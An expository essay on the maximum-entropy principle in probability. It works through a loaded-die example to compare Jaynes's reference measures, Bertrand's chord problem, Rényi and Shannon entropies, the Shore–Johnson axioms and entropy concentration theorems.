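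Some changes of description don't affect the probabilities the rule gives. If the second gambler had recorded whether it was raining, every face would have split in two, and the probabilities of the faces would have stayed the same. *Measure Selection* (2013) states more generally that the maximum-entropy rule satisfies language independence but fails representation independence. The failure arises when a finer description splits some outcomes and not others.

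Halpern and Koller show that if a rule's answers never depend on how the problem is described, and the rule also ignores irrelevant information, it can do essentially no more than draw the logical consequences of what it is given. With such a rule, the gambler could again say only that the ticket is worth between nothing and £70. Reaching any definite answer therefore requires depending on a list of outcomes, and switching from Shannon's entropy to another measure would not remove that dependence.

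### Side or area

For continuous quantities, changing the coordinate has the same effect as splitting outcomes. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1 metre. Maximising −∫ p ln p over densities for the side gives a uniform density, so the probability that the side is below half a metre is 1/2. But the area is between 0 and 1 square metre, and maximising over densities for the area makes the area uniform instead. A side below half a metre means an area below a quarter of a square metre, so the probability is now 1/4.

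The conflict arises because the uncorrected entropy depends on the coordinate. If y is a new coordinate for x, the density for y is the density for x divided by |dy/dx|, and the entropy changes by the expectation of ln|dy/dx|. The distribution that is uniform in the side has an entropy of 0 when calculated with the side and −0.31 when calculated with the area. For the distribution that is uniform in the area, the values are −0.19 and 0. Which distribution has the higher entropy therefore depends on the coordinate used.

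Jaynes's correction comes from treating the continuous case as a limit of discrete ones. Place n points along the range so that, as n grows, the share of points per unit length near x approaches m(x). Neighbouring points near x are then 1/(n m(x)) apart, and each carries a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). Substituting this into the discrete entropy gives

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ≈ ln n − ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

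The term ln n grows without limit, but it is the same for every density and cannot affect which one is largest. What remains to be maximised is

H(p; m) = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

A change of coordinate multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the integral stay the same. When m has a total of 1, this is minus the relative entropy of p from m. With a constraint on the expectation of f, the solution becomes

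p(x) = m(x) exp(−λf(x))/Z, where Z = ∫ m(x) exp(−λf(x)) dx.

### From assigning to updating

The formula now gives consistent answers in every coordinate, but it contains a function, m, that the analyst has to choose. For the square, the only constraint is the range, so λ drops out and p is just m, normalized. If m is constant in the side, the answer is 1/2, and if it is constant in the area, the answer is 1/4. Jaynes recognized this and wrote that, apart from a constant factor, m is the prior describing "complete ignorance" of x, and that finding it is the old problem of Bayesian statistics.

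Dimitrov (2007), in *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, argues that these arbitrary weights led to the shift from assigning probabilities to updating them. The rule now changes a prior m as little as the new constraint allows, as measured by relative entropy. Dimitrov accepts this use of the rule. The second gambler listed two kinds of six, which is the same as starting with a probability of 2/7 for a six and 1/7 for every other face. Updating that prior to an expected score of 4.5 gives a six a probability of 0.42. This result is sensible if the gambler had grounds for the 2/7, such as having heard that the die came from a batch in which some had two sixes, but worthless if the 2/7 came only from how the gambler kept records.

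Caticha accepts the change and presents the method from the outset as one for updating, though how such updating fits with Bayes's theorem is disputed. It is easy to defend changing an opinion no more than new information requires when there is an opinion to change, but the gambler started with none. For that case, Dimitrov proposes the Fisher functional, which depends on a length scale instead of the reference measure m.

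### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

Jaynes thought that he could determine the reference measure m without an arbitrary choice. He again required that people with the same information reach the same conclusions. If a change of unit or origin turns a problem into another about which we know just as much, the measure must have the same form in both. He called this the method of transformation groups, and regarded it as indifference between problems rather than between events.

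He applied it, for instance, to the unknown rate of a random process timed by two observers whose clocks run at different speeds. The same reasoning works for a length s. Let one person measure it in one unit and another in a unit that makes every number q times as large, so that s′ = qs. Both describe the same object, so m(s) ds must equal m′(s′) ds′. If neither knows anything about the scale, m and m′ are the same function, and

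m(s) = q m(qs) for every positive q.

Setting s = 1 gives m(q) = m(1)/q, so the measure is proportional to 1/s. For a position whose origin is unknown, the corresponding equation is m(x) = m(x + b), so m is constant.

This resolves the conflict between side and area. If the measure for the side is ds/s, the measure for the area a = s² is half of da/a, which has the same form. But it gives neither 1/2 nor 1/4 as the probability of a side below half a metre. The integral of 1/s from zero to one half is infinite, so all the probability moves towards squares of zero size. A usable answer requires a smallest side. With a minimum of 10 centimetres, the probability is 0.70, and with a minimum of 1 centimetre it is 0.85. The maximum of 1 metre in the original problem had already broken the symmetry, since it is information about scale.

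Jaynes acknowledged that these measures often cannot serve as distributions. He wrote that nobody's ignorance of scale extends from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, and that the symmetry holds only over a limited range. He regarded m as a first step, to be followed by maximising entropy under the known constraints, but this second step does not always yield a valid distribution. If a positive quantity has a known expectation and its measure is 1/x, the solution would be proportional to exp(−λx)/x, which still has infinite area near zero. The exponential density for the bus depended on m being constant.

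The symmetries also depend on what the analyst knows. For an unknown chance θ of success, Jaynes's argument leads to a measure proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Under this measure, a chemist who sees one sample of an unlabelled compound dissolve would infer that every sample will, whereas Laplace's uniform prior gives the next sample a 2/3 probability of dissolving. Jaynes considered the first inference closer to how chemists reason. He added that the uniform prior is appropriate for someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. So "complete ignorance" covers at least two states of knowledge, and the analyst has to decide which one applies before using a symmetry.

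His best-known application is to Bertrand's problem, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the nineteenth century. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing a point on the circumference and then a direction gives 1/3. Choosing the chord's midpoint along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing it anywhere in the disc gives 1/4.

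Jaynes argued that the answer must not depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, because the problem does not specify them. Invariance under rotation means that the density of chord midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre. Invariance under changes of size makes it proportional to r^(q−2) for some constant q. The chord is longer than the side of the triangle when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, which has probability (1/2)^q. If long straws fall on the floor without regard to where the circle is, moving the circle should not change the distribution of chords. This requires q = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes threw straws at a circle and got results that agreed with this prediction.

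Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can produce each of Bertrand's answers, because the equations that express a symmetry depend on how the chord is made. Drory stood a thin stick upright at a random point on the circumference and let it fall. A falling stick can make chords in two circles only if both circles pass through the point where it stood, so moving the circle means turning it about that point. Invariance under these turns makes every direction of fall equally probable, so the answer is 1/3. In 700 attempts the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the side of the triangle, a proportion of 0.339.

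Jaynes's calculation agrees with his straws because it describes straws, just as Drory's describes falling sticks. The agreement therefore does not show that 1/2 is the answer for a chord about which we know nothing. Drory still values the method for finding the right distribution once someone has specified the procedure, especially where it is hard to see which cases are equally possible. Jaynes claimed less than his use of Bertrand's problem suggests, since he required the statement of a problem to suggest a definite group of transformations. Even then, the group may be too small to fix m. If we are ignorant of the scale σ of a distribution but not of its position μ, the argument gives k(μ)/σ and leaves the function k undetermined.

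## Least committed as carrying the least information

Suppose the expected score is 4.5 and each face counts once. The most familiar reason for choosing the distribution with the largest entropy is that entropy measures missing information. On this view, a gambler who adopts any other feasible distribution pretends to know more than the expected score. The entropy of "Heavy six" is 0.116 nats below the maximum, so a gambler who adopted it would be adding 0.116 nats of information that nobody supplied. This reasoning works only if Shannon's formula is the right measure of missing information.

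### Shannon's conditions

Shannon offered an argument for the formula in 1948. He wanted a number H(p₁, …, pₙ) for how uncertain someone is about an outcome, and he laid down three conditions:

- H changes continuously with the probabilities.
- If all n outcomes are equally probable, H increases with n.
- If someone splits a choice into two stages, H for the whole choice equals H for the first stage plus the average H of the second stage, weighted by the probabilities of reaching each second choice.

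The condition about stages is called grouping. Suppose the gambler first asks whether the die will show a six. Under "heavy six", the chances are even, so the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693. If the answer is no, five equally probable faces remain, with an uncertainty of ln 5, or 1.609. The gambler reaches this second stage half the time, so grouping requires a total of 0.693 + ½ × 1.609 = 1.498, which is the Shannon entropy of "heavy six".

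The proof relies mainly on grouping. Let A(n) be the uncertainty about n equally probable outcomes. Choosing one of mn outcomes amounts to choosing one of m groups and then one of its n members, so A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). Since A also increases with n, A(n) must equal K ln n, where the positive constant K sets the unit.

For unequal probabilities, imagine N equally probable tickets, of which nᵢ carry outcome i, so that pᵢ = nᵢ/N. Drawing a ticket amounts to drawing an outcome and then one of its tickets. Grouping therefore gives

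K ln N = H(p) + Σ pᵢ K ln nᵢ,

and rearranging gives H(p) = −K Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

Many other formulas are continuous and increase with the number of equally probable outcomes, so the case for Shannon's depends on grouping. Grouping is compelling when uncertainty is a quantity that adds up from stage to stage, such as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a message. It is less obvious that a gambler's ignorance about a die must add up this way. Shannon himself wrote that his theory did not need the theorem, and that the real justification for the definition lay in its implications, which for him concerned communication.

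### Rényi's entropies and another answer for the die

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi kept a weaker requirement, that uncertainties about independent quantities add. This leaves room for a whole family of entropies, one for each positive order q other than 1:

H_q(p) = ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q).

Rényi's formula approaches Shannon's entropy as its order q approaches 1, and for n equally probable outcomes it gives ln n at every order. Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of the surprise, −ln pᵢ. Rényi's formula instead averages exp((1 − q) × surprise), then takes the logarithm and divides by 1 − q. As a result, orders above 1 give more weight to the probable outcomes, and orders below 1 give more weight to the improbable ones.

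Order-2 entropy is simple to interpret because it depends only on Σ pᵢ², the probability that two independent throws show the same face. For "heavy six" it is only 1.20, whereas grouping would require 1.50. So anyone who measures uncertainty by how rarely two throws match has to give up grouping.

Maximising the entropy of order 2 means minimising Σ pᵢ². The derivative of this sum with respect to pᵢ is 2pᵢ, and Lagrange's method sets it equal to a constant plus a multiple of i. The probabilities therefore rise in a straight line, and because they sum to 1, pᵢ = 1/6 + b(i − 3.5). The squares of i − 3.5 sum to 17.5 over the six faces, so the expected score is 3.5 + 17.5b. Setting it to 4.5 gives

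pᵢ = 1/6 + (i − 3.5)/17.5.

The solution for order ½ is also easy to calculate. It has pᵢ proportional to 1/(c − i)², with c about 9.56.

| Face | Order ½ | Shannon | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.369 | 0.348 | 0.310 |

The £100 ticket on a six is worth about £37, £35 or £31, depending on the order of entropy used. Each distribution carries the least information by its own measure. Shannon's distribution has a higher Shannon entropy than the order-2 distribution (1.614 compared with 1.595) but a lower entropy of order 2 (1.479 compared with 1.497). Telling the gambler to add no information therefore does not settle which column to use.

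Order 2 has a defect that is visible without any axioms. When the expected score is above 4.67, the straight line makes the probability of a one negative, so the rule has to set it to zero. If the expected score is 5, the probabilities of a one and a two are both zero. Ruling out two faces is a strong commitment to draw from an average, and the "top four" distribution was unattractive for the same reason. Every order above 1 rules out faces when the expected score is high enough, but orders below 1 never do, so avoiding this defect narrows the family without singling out Shannon's entropy.

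### Conditions on the rule instead of the measure

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson of the US Naval Research Laboratory asked what conditions a rule for choosing distributions must meet so that two legitimate ways of solving the same problem always give the same answer, rather than asking what measures information. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes Shannon's conditions, which in the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin's rigorous form characterise entropy as a measure of information, from Shore and Johnson's, which characterise the consistency of an inference procedure.

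Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the four original axioms in roughly these terms:

- Uniqueness: the rule gives a single answer.
- Invariance: relabelling the outcomes does not change the answer. For a continuous quantity, neither does changing the coordinate, provided the prior changes with it.
- Subset independence: the analyst can treat separate groups of outcomes one at a time, using conditional probabilities, or all together.
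- System independence: given separate information about independent systems, the analyst can treat the systems one at a time or jointly.

Later versions add a fifth axiom, that the answer is uniform when there is no information at all.

To illustrate subset independence, suppose a gambler knows that odd and even scores are equally probable and that the odd scores have an expectation of 4. Maximum entropy gives the one, three and five probabilities of 0.058, 0.134 and 0.308, and each even face 1/6, whether the gambler solves for the odd and even faces separately and combines the results or solves for all six faces at once. If the expectation of the odd scores were 3 instead, the even faces would still each have probability 1/6. A rule that favors smooth distributions, such as the minimum-Fisher rule, would instead raise the probabilities of the four and the six when the probability of the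 five is high.

Uniqueness, invariance and subset independence together restrict the rule to maximising a sum Σ g(pᵢ), or an increasing function of such a sum. The entropy of order 2 is still allowed, because maximising it minimises a sum of squares. The system independence axiom is supposed to rule it out.

Suppose the gambler has a red die and a blue die, each with an expected score of 4.5, and no information about any link between them. As with the two throws earlier, Shannon's entropy gives the same answer whether the gambler treats the dice separately or jointly, but the entropy of order 2 does not. Under order 2, the joint calculation changes even the probabilities for the red die alone, raising the probability of a six from 0.310 to 0.322. It also has the gambler treat one die as evidence about the other without any reason to. If the red die shows a six, the expected score of the blue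 die falls from 4.5 to 4.13, and if the red die shows a one, the score rises to 5.58.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only relative entropy, or a measure that always selects the same distribution, satisfies their axioms. Others reached similar results from different starting points. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argued that within a rather narrow setting a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the maximum-entropy rule.

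In *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, Csiszar (1991) considered rules for selecting a vector that satisfies linear constraints, whether or not its components are probabilities. A rule satisfies his basic postulates exactly when it minimises some function, which measures the distance from a prior guess if there is one. Further postulates narrow the choice to least squares if components may be negative and to relative entropy if they must be positive. The order-2 solution for the die is the least-squares solution, since minimising Σ pᵢ² also minimises the squared distance from the fair die. With an expected score of 5, unrestricted least squares gives face 1 a value of −0.048. A negative value may be acceptable when reconstructing an electrical signal, but not as a probability. Csiszar's result therefore explains why order 2 looks natural and why it goes wrong near zero.

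### Where the uniqueness proof asks too much

Uffink argued in 1995 that Shore and Johnson's proof assumes more than their axiom of system independence justifies. The axiom concerns independent systems, but the proof requires the joint distribution to be a product whenever the prior is a product and each constraint concerns only one system. A person can have no information about a link between two systems without knowing that there is none.

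*Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) refers to a standard illustration involving the eye colour and handedness of kangaroos. Suppose a third of kangaroos have blue eyes and a third are left-handed. The proportion with both traits could be anything from zero to a third. Maximising Shannon's entropy gives 1/9, which makes handedness unrelated to eye colour. Maximising an entropy of order 2 instead gives 1/12, so only a quarter of blue-eyed kangaroos are left-handed. Shore and Johnson's proof requires 1/9, although 1/12 fits the known proportions just as well.

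If the analyst does know that two systems are independent, the search should cover only products. For a product, Σ pᵢⱼ^q equals Σ uᵢ^q times Σ vⱼ^q, where u and v are the distributions for the two systems. The Rényi entropies of the systems therefore add, and maximising their sum is the same as maximising each separately. On this reading, every positive order satisfies system independence. Jizba and Korbel state the result as Uffink's theorem: a rule satisfies the axioms if and only if it maximises

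(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for some positive q, or an increasing function of this quantity. Shannon's entropy is the limiting case as q approaches 1.

Uffink is right about the logic, but the stronger requirement is still attractive. Someone who has to choose a single number for the kangaroos must take a position on whether the traits are linked. 1/9 is the only number for which learning a kangaroo's eye colour leaves the probability that it is left-handed unchanged, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer 1/12. However, "treat systems as unrelated until there is evidence of a link" is a principle about what to believe in ignorance, and it goes beyond requiring two methods of calculation to agree. If it is a premise, consistency alone does not establish Shannon's entropy.

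### Replies from physics

In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) accept the weaker reading and try to derive relative entropy from it. Their axiom covers systems known to be independent, and they impose the product form as an additional constraint. For identical systems, they prove that the axiom leaves a family of entropies with a parameter η, equivalent to the Rényi entropies of order η + 1, with relative entropy as the case η = 0.

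Caticha and Giffin then argue that η cannot depend on the person, because people with the same prior and the same information must reach the same conclusion. It must therefore belong to the system. But a system on Earth and one in a distant galaxy are independent, and a joint inference about both uses only one η, so the two must share it. The same argument applies to any other pair, so η is a universal constant. This does not fix its value, since η = 1 for everything would be just as consistent. They settle the value by experiment. Statistical mechanics, which uses η = 0, succeeds for systems at or near thermal equilibrium, in their words "without any known exceptions".

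Choosing an entropy by its agreement with experiment is sensible in physics, but it fits poorly with Jaynes's claim that the maximum-entropy distribution is the best estimate whether or not it agrees with experiment. If Jaynes is right, agreement with experiment cannot identify the right entropy. Caticha and Giffin do not need his claim, because they treat entropy as a tool for updating that "needs no interpretation", whether as disorder, uncertainty or amount of information. Their argument therefore does not help to show that the selected distribution carries the least information.

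A second dispute concerned the entropy that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988, (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1). It is nonadditive, meaning that the entropies of independent systems do not sum to the entropy of the combined system. In 2013, Steve Pressé, Kingshuk Ghosh, Julian Lee and Ken Dill used Shore and Johnson's axioms to argue that such entropies introduce biases the data do not warrant. The unexplained link between the red and blue dice is a bias of this kind. Tsallis replied in 2015 that the axioms are inadequate for many kinds of complex systems, whose parts are strongly correlated.

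Pressé and his colleagues answered in *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (2015) that the axioms do apply to correlated systems. The axioms require the joint distribution to be a product only when the data about the systems come separately, and evidence of a correlation can enter as data. For the dice, a gambler who knows that the scores tend to rise together can add the expectation of their product as a constraint, and the maximum-entropy distribution will then be correlated. This seems the better way to handle a known correlation because the analyst can state the correlation and the source of the evidence, whereas choosing q = 2 builds in a particular correlation without stating either.

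But nonadditivity does not cause the trouble. Rényi's entropy of order 2 is additive and Tsallis's is not, yet both increase as Σ pᵢ² falls, so they select the same distribution under the same constraints. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"*, make this point against two physicists who had argued that Rényi's entropy violates the axioms. Part of the physicists' argument relied on a test that only entropies written as a plain sum can pass. Taking the logarithm of such a sum makes it fail the test but does not change which distributions it selects. Jizba and Korbel also note that the axioms were designed for ordinary expectations. Physicists who use Tsallis's entropy sometimes constrain "escort" averages instead, in which the weights are proportional to pᵢ^q, and the axioms do not directly cover those.

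Jizba and Korbel think Shannon's entropy requires an additional axiom, strong system independence, which lets the analyst treat any two disjoint parts of a system as having independent distributions. They consider this reasonable when the number of available states grows exponentially with the number of parts, as it typically does when interactions are short-range. They see no justification for the axiom in strongly correlated systems, where the number can grow more slowly.

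Unlike Caticha and Giffin, they do not restrict the joint search to products, and they accept that orders other than 1 produce correlations even when the constraints are separate. But the joint calculation can also change the distribution of each part. It raises the red die's probability of a six from 0.310 to 0.322 at order 2, and from 0.369 to 0.374 at order ½. The result therefore depends on whether the gambler treats the dice separately or together, which system independence was meant to rule out. The Rényi family satisfies the axiom when the analyst imposes independence, as in Caticha and Giffin's version, but not in general when the analyst leaves it open.

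Jizba and Korbel also give an example in which Shannon's entropy appears to be the one that goes beyond the data. An experimenter has a pair of qubits, the simplest quantum systems, and knows only the average b of one joint measurement on them. When b is 0.45, maximising Shannon's entropy gives probabilities of 0.526, 0.199, 0.199 and 0.076 to four basic states of the pair. A mixture of these states is entangled whenever one of the probabilities exceeds ½, so the experimenter would infer entanglement. Maximising the entropy of order 2 gives 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025. These probabilities give the same average without entanglement. Jizba and Korbel hold that a correct method should not infer entanglement when an unentangled state also fits the data. An experimenter who planned to use the entanglement for communication would want to know that it might not exist.

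However, any one distribution chosen from the feasible set has some properties that the constraints do not force on it. For example, the maximum-entropy die gives a six a probability above one third, but many feasible dice do not. An experimenter who mainly wants to avoid falsely reporting entanglement has a reason to look at all the feasible states, or to treat a false report as a serious error. That does not show that the order-2 distribution contains less information overall.

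Their other example comes from proton collisions at very high energies. The momenta of the emerging particles, measured perpendicular to the beam, fit distributions from this family with q between 1.05 and 1.10 better than they fit the Shannon solution. Jizba and Korbel explain the fit by temperatures that vary from one collision to the next. But a defender of Shannon's entropy can accept this explanation, use Shannon's entropy at each temperature, and then average over the temperatures. The data therefore show that a single expected energy is not enough information to predict the momenta, but not which entropy measures missing information.

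*When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), by the same two physicists, connects the two sets of axioms. If a generalised arithmetic replaces ordinary addition in Shannon and Khinchin's conditions, both sets lead to the same one-parameter family. So anyone who wants the two approaches to confirm Shannon's formula independently has to defend ordinary grouping in Shannon and Khinchin's axioms and the product rule in Shore and Johnson's.

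### Two results from 2026

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, set out to close the gap that Uffink found. They start from the principle that an inference method should give the same answer to every equivalent form of a problem. They illustrate this with a building that has four rooms on the first floor, three on the second and two on the third. Someone who knows how many people are on the first floor has to estimate how many are in each room. If that number changes from five to seven, the estimates for the other floors should stay the same, and so should the proportions among the first-floor rooms, because the new information concerns neither.

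Requirements of this kind restrict the method to minimising an f-divergence from some reference measure. Trésor and colleagues then require the method to process information about the total in a group independently of information about how that total is distributed. This leaves the α-divergences, which select the same distributions as Rényi's entropies when the reference measure is uniform. To isolate relative entropy, they must also require the method to process information about expectations independently of information about the distribution. They express this as invariance under reweighting, which multiplies the measure of each possibility by its own positive factor. None of Shore and Johnson's axioms governs such reweightings.

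Relative entropy has a related advantage when information is corrected. Suppose a gambler starts with a fair die, hears that the expected score is 4, and later hears a correction to 4.5. Minimising relative entropy multiplies the current probabilities mᵢ by an exponential factor each time. The product of two exponential factors is another exponential factor, so the gambler ends with a probability of 0.348 for a six, the same as if he had heard 4.5 at once. Minimising the divergence of order 2, Σ pᵢ²/mᵢ, multiplies them by a linear factor each time, and the product of two linear factors is not linear. The gambler then ends with 0.327 for a six, but would have reached 0.310 if he had heard 4.5 at once.

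It is reasonable to want a method that does not depend on such detours, though a gambler who remembers the fair die could return to it when the correction arrives. Trésor and colleagues identified a premise strong enough to exclude the Rényi family, and their need to add it confirms Uffink's point about the original axioms. Their result also leaves the choice of reference measure partly open. Symmetry under relabelling the nine rooms suggests giving the first floor 4/9 of the people, while symmetry under relabelling the three floors suggests 1/3. A person can use either figure consistently, so consistency does not determine which is less committed.

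Bec and colleagues' approximation theorem also singles out relative entropy among the smooth f-divergences, and it holds for any linearly independent set of known expectations.

The die shows how another divergence fails. Suppose the truth is "heavy six", and the gambler uses the f-divergence of order 2 both to select a distribution and to measure how well it approximates the truth. The candidate approximations are then the straight-line distributions. The best of them by this divergence has an expected score of 4.25, but the true expectation is 4.5, so a gambler who knows only the true expectation cannot find it.

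This result depends on the restriction to f-divergences. Bec and colleagues note that every Bregman divergence, a class that includes squared distance, also makes matching and best approximation coincide. Under squared distance, the best straight-line approximation to "heavy six" has an expected score of 4.5 and is the order-2 solution in the table. So the gambler who prefers order 2 can claim the same guarantee by measuring errors with squared distance. The theorem is a reason to prefer relative entropy only for someone who already has a reason to measure error with an f-divergence.

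## Least committed as arising in the most ways

Shannon's entropy can also be defended by counting, without first deciding how information should be measured. Jaynes credited this argument to Graham Wallis, who suggested it to him in 1962. Suppose a blindfolded gambler divides the total probability of 1 into N equal units and throws them one at a time into six identical boxes, one for each face of a die. The share of units in a box becomes that face's probability. If the expected score is not 4.5, the gambler discards the result and starts again. Counting the ways each distribution can arise shows which one is most likely to be kept.

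With ten units there are 6¹⁰ equally probable scatterings, about 60 million, and 831,204 of them meet the constraint. "One or six" arises in 120 ways, "four or five" in 252 and "heavy six" in 30,240. Three distributions tie for the most, at 50,400 ways each. One of them gives the faces probabilities of 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. In general, if nᵢ units land in box i, the number of ways is

W = N!/(n₁! n₂! … n₆!).

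Stirling's formula approximates ln n! by n ln n − n when n is large. Writing pᵢ for nᵢ/N gives

ln W ≈ N ln N − Σ nᵢ ln nᵢ = −N Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = N H(p).

The most common survivor is therefore the one with the highest entropy, and it approaches the maximum-entropy distribution as N grows. Even a small difference in entropy can mean a large difference in the number of ways a distribution can arise. With 1,000 units, the most common survivor's entropy is only 0.116 higher than that of "heavy six", but it arises in more than 10⁵⁰ times as many ways.

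The widths of the boxes act as the reference measure. If one box were twice as wide as the others and caught twice as many units, the most common surviving distribution would minimise relative entropy from the widths. It is also unclear why anyone's beliefs should resemble the result of scattering units blindfolded. The argument is easier to assess when the units are actual throws.

### How closely the sequences cluster

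Suppose 1,000 throws of a die have averaged 4.5, and consider every sequence of results with that average. Jaynes's concentration theorem describes how far the entropy of their frequencies typically falls below the maximum, which is reached at p*. For frequencies f with this average, the shortfall g equals D(f‖p*), which near p* is about ½ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ*)²/pᵢ*. The number of sequences of N throws with frequencies f is roughly proportional to exp(−Ng), so it follows a bell curve around p*.

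It follows that 2Ng has approximately a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of squares is the number of degrees of freedom that the constraints leave, which is four for the die. In that case, the share of sequences whose entropy falls short by more than g is about

(1 + Ng) exp(−Ng).

This equals 0.05 when Ng is 4.74, so for 1,000 throws g is 0.0047. About 95 per cent of the sequences therefore have frequencies with an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614, and about 95 per cent contain between 327 and 368 sixes. The order-2 Rényi solution corresponds to 310 sixes, and its entropy is 0.018 below the maximum. Fewer than one sequence in a million falls that far short. Someone who considers all these sequences equally probable has a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy to Rényi's that doesn't rely on any of the disputed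 axioms.

Jaynes found the relation by accident while rechecking his analysis of dice data from Rudolph Wolf, a nineteenth-century Swiss astronomer. He noticed that N times the entropy shortfall was always half the chi-squared value he had calculated earlier. Jaynes (1989) tells the story in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, which he wrote in 1979.

His theorem describes a limit and assumes that the constraint holds exactly, but an odd number of throws can never average exactly 4.5. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, therefore allow a tolerance on the constraint and calculate how many throws are enough for a stated degree of concentration. The tolerance has to be small, since most sequences that average between 4 and 5 average close to 4. Clustering appears even with small numbers. With five balls and three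 bins, there are 21 possible lists of frequencies, and the six closest to uniform account for 150 of the 243 assignments.

### From counting to conditional probability

Sanov's theorem extends the count to independent throws of a die with any probabilities P. A sequence with frequencies f has probability exp(N Σ fᵢ ln Pᵢ), and there are about exp(N H(f)) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a total probability of about exp(−N D(f‖P)). There are at most (N + 1)⁶ possible lists of frequencies, and this number grows much more slowly than the exponentials shrink. The probability that the frequencies fall in some set A is therefore governed by the member of A closest to P:

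−(1/N) ln Pr(f in A) → the smallest D(f‖P) for f in A,

provided A is regular enough. For a fair die and an average of at least 4.5, the smallest value is 0.178, so the probability falls roughly like exp(−0.178N). The corresponding theorem for a continuous random path has the Fisher functional in place of relative entropy.

Sakthivadivel (2025) explains in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* that if the improbable average occurs, the sample frequencies converge to the "least improbable" of the improbable distributions, which is the feasible one with the smallest relative entropy from P. By the conditional limit theorem, each individual throw in the average also has approximately this distribution. Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved the theorem in 1981, and Imre Csiszár extended it in 1984. If P is uniform, the limit is the maximum-entropy distribution.

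The theorem applies to throws already included in the average, whereas Jaynes's problem was about the next throw. If someone threw a fair die 1,000 times and the results averaged 4.5, the probability that the seventeenth throw was a six is 0.348. The probability of a six on the next throw is still 1/6, because independent throws of a die known to be fair give no information about later ones.

Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, calls these questions retrodiction and prediction, and observes that writers on maximum entropy rarely make clear which one they are answering. Symmetry and counting can settle retrodiction, but prediction also requires an assumption about how past throws bear on future ones. In any case, a gambler who saw the average would stop believing the die was fair, since the probability that a fair die averages 4.5 or more over 1,000 throws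 is below 10⁻⁷⁷.

In physics, the aim is often retrodiction. A physicist who fixes the total energy of a gas wants to know about the molecules that share that energy, not about another molecule from elsewhere. This fits Shalizi's conclusion in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that the method works in special circumstances as a shortcut for exact probability calculations, and that its success does not come from a logic of induction.

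### Counting distributions instead of sequences

Oikonomou and Grünwald warn against confusing the number of ways of constructing an object with the number of objects that satisfy the constraints. If we count the objects and treat every feasible distribution as equally probable, a forecast averages over the feasible set, which gives the set's centre.

If a die with faces 1, 2 and 3 has an expected score of 2.5, then p₃ = p₁ + 0.5 and p₂ = 0.5 − 2p₁, so p₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The midpoint of this range gives the distribution (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), while maximum entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

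Landy (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of inference*, shows what the centre is good for. If all feasible distributions are equally likely to be the true one, choosing the centre minimises the expected squared distance from the truth. He also finds that, when there are many outcomes, the centre is close to the maximum-entropy distribution under weak constraints and far from it under strong ones. The six-sided die shows the same pattern:

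| Face | Maximum entropy, score 4.5 | Centre, score 4.5 | Maximum entropy, score 5.5 | Centre, score 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.224 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.348 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.772 |

When the mean roll is 4.5, the £100 ticket on a six is worth about 50p less at the centre of the feasible set than under the maximum-entropy distribution. When the mean is 5.5, it is worth £77 at the centre instead of £66. The feasible set then has five corners, each combining the six with one other face, and the centre is their average. A five has a probability of 0.5 in one corner and zero in the other four, so its probability at the centre is only 0.1.

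Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, reports that Bayesian answers to Jaynes's die problem "depart radically" from the maximum-entropy answer and are much more probable. The table suggests that the size of the departure depends heavily on the prior and the average. The departure is small with an even prior over distributions and a long run averaging 4.5.

The centre depends on the choice of coordinates, as in Dimitrov's comparison, so it is no more free of assumptions than the count of sequences. For the three-sided die with a long-run average of 2.5, spreading belief evenly over the probabilities gives a three a probability of 0.625, while spreading it evenly over their square roots gives 0.619.

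### An argument about a three-sided die

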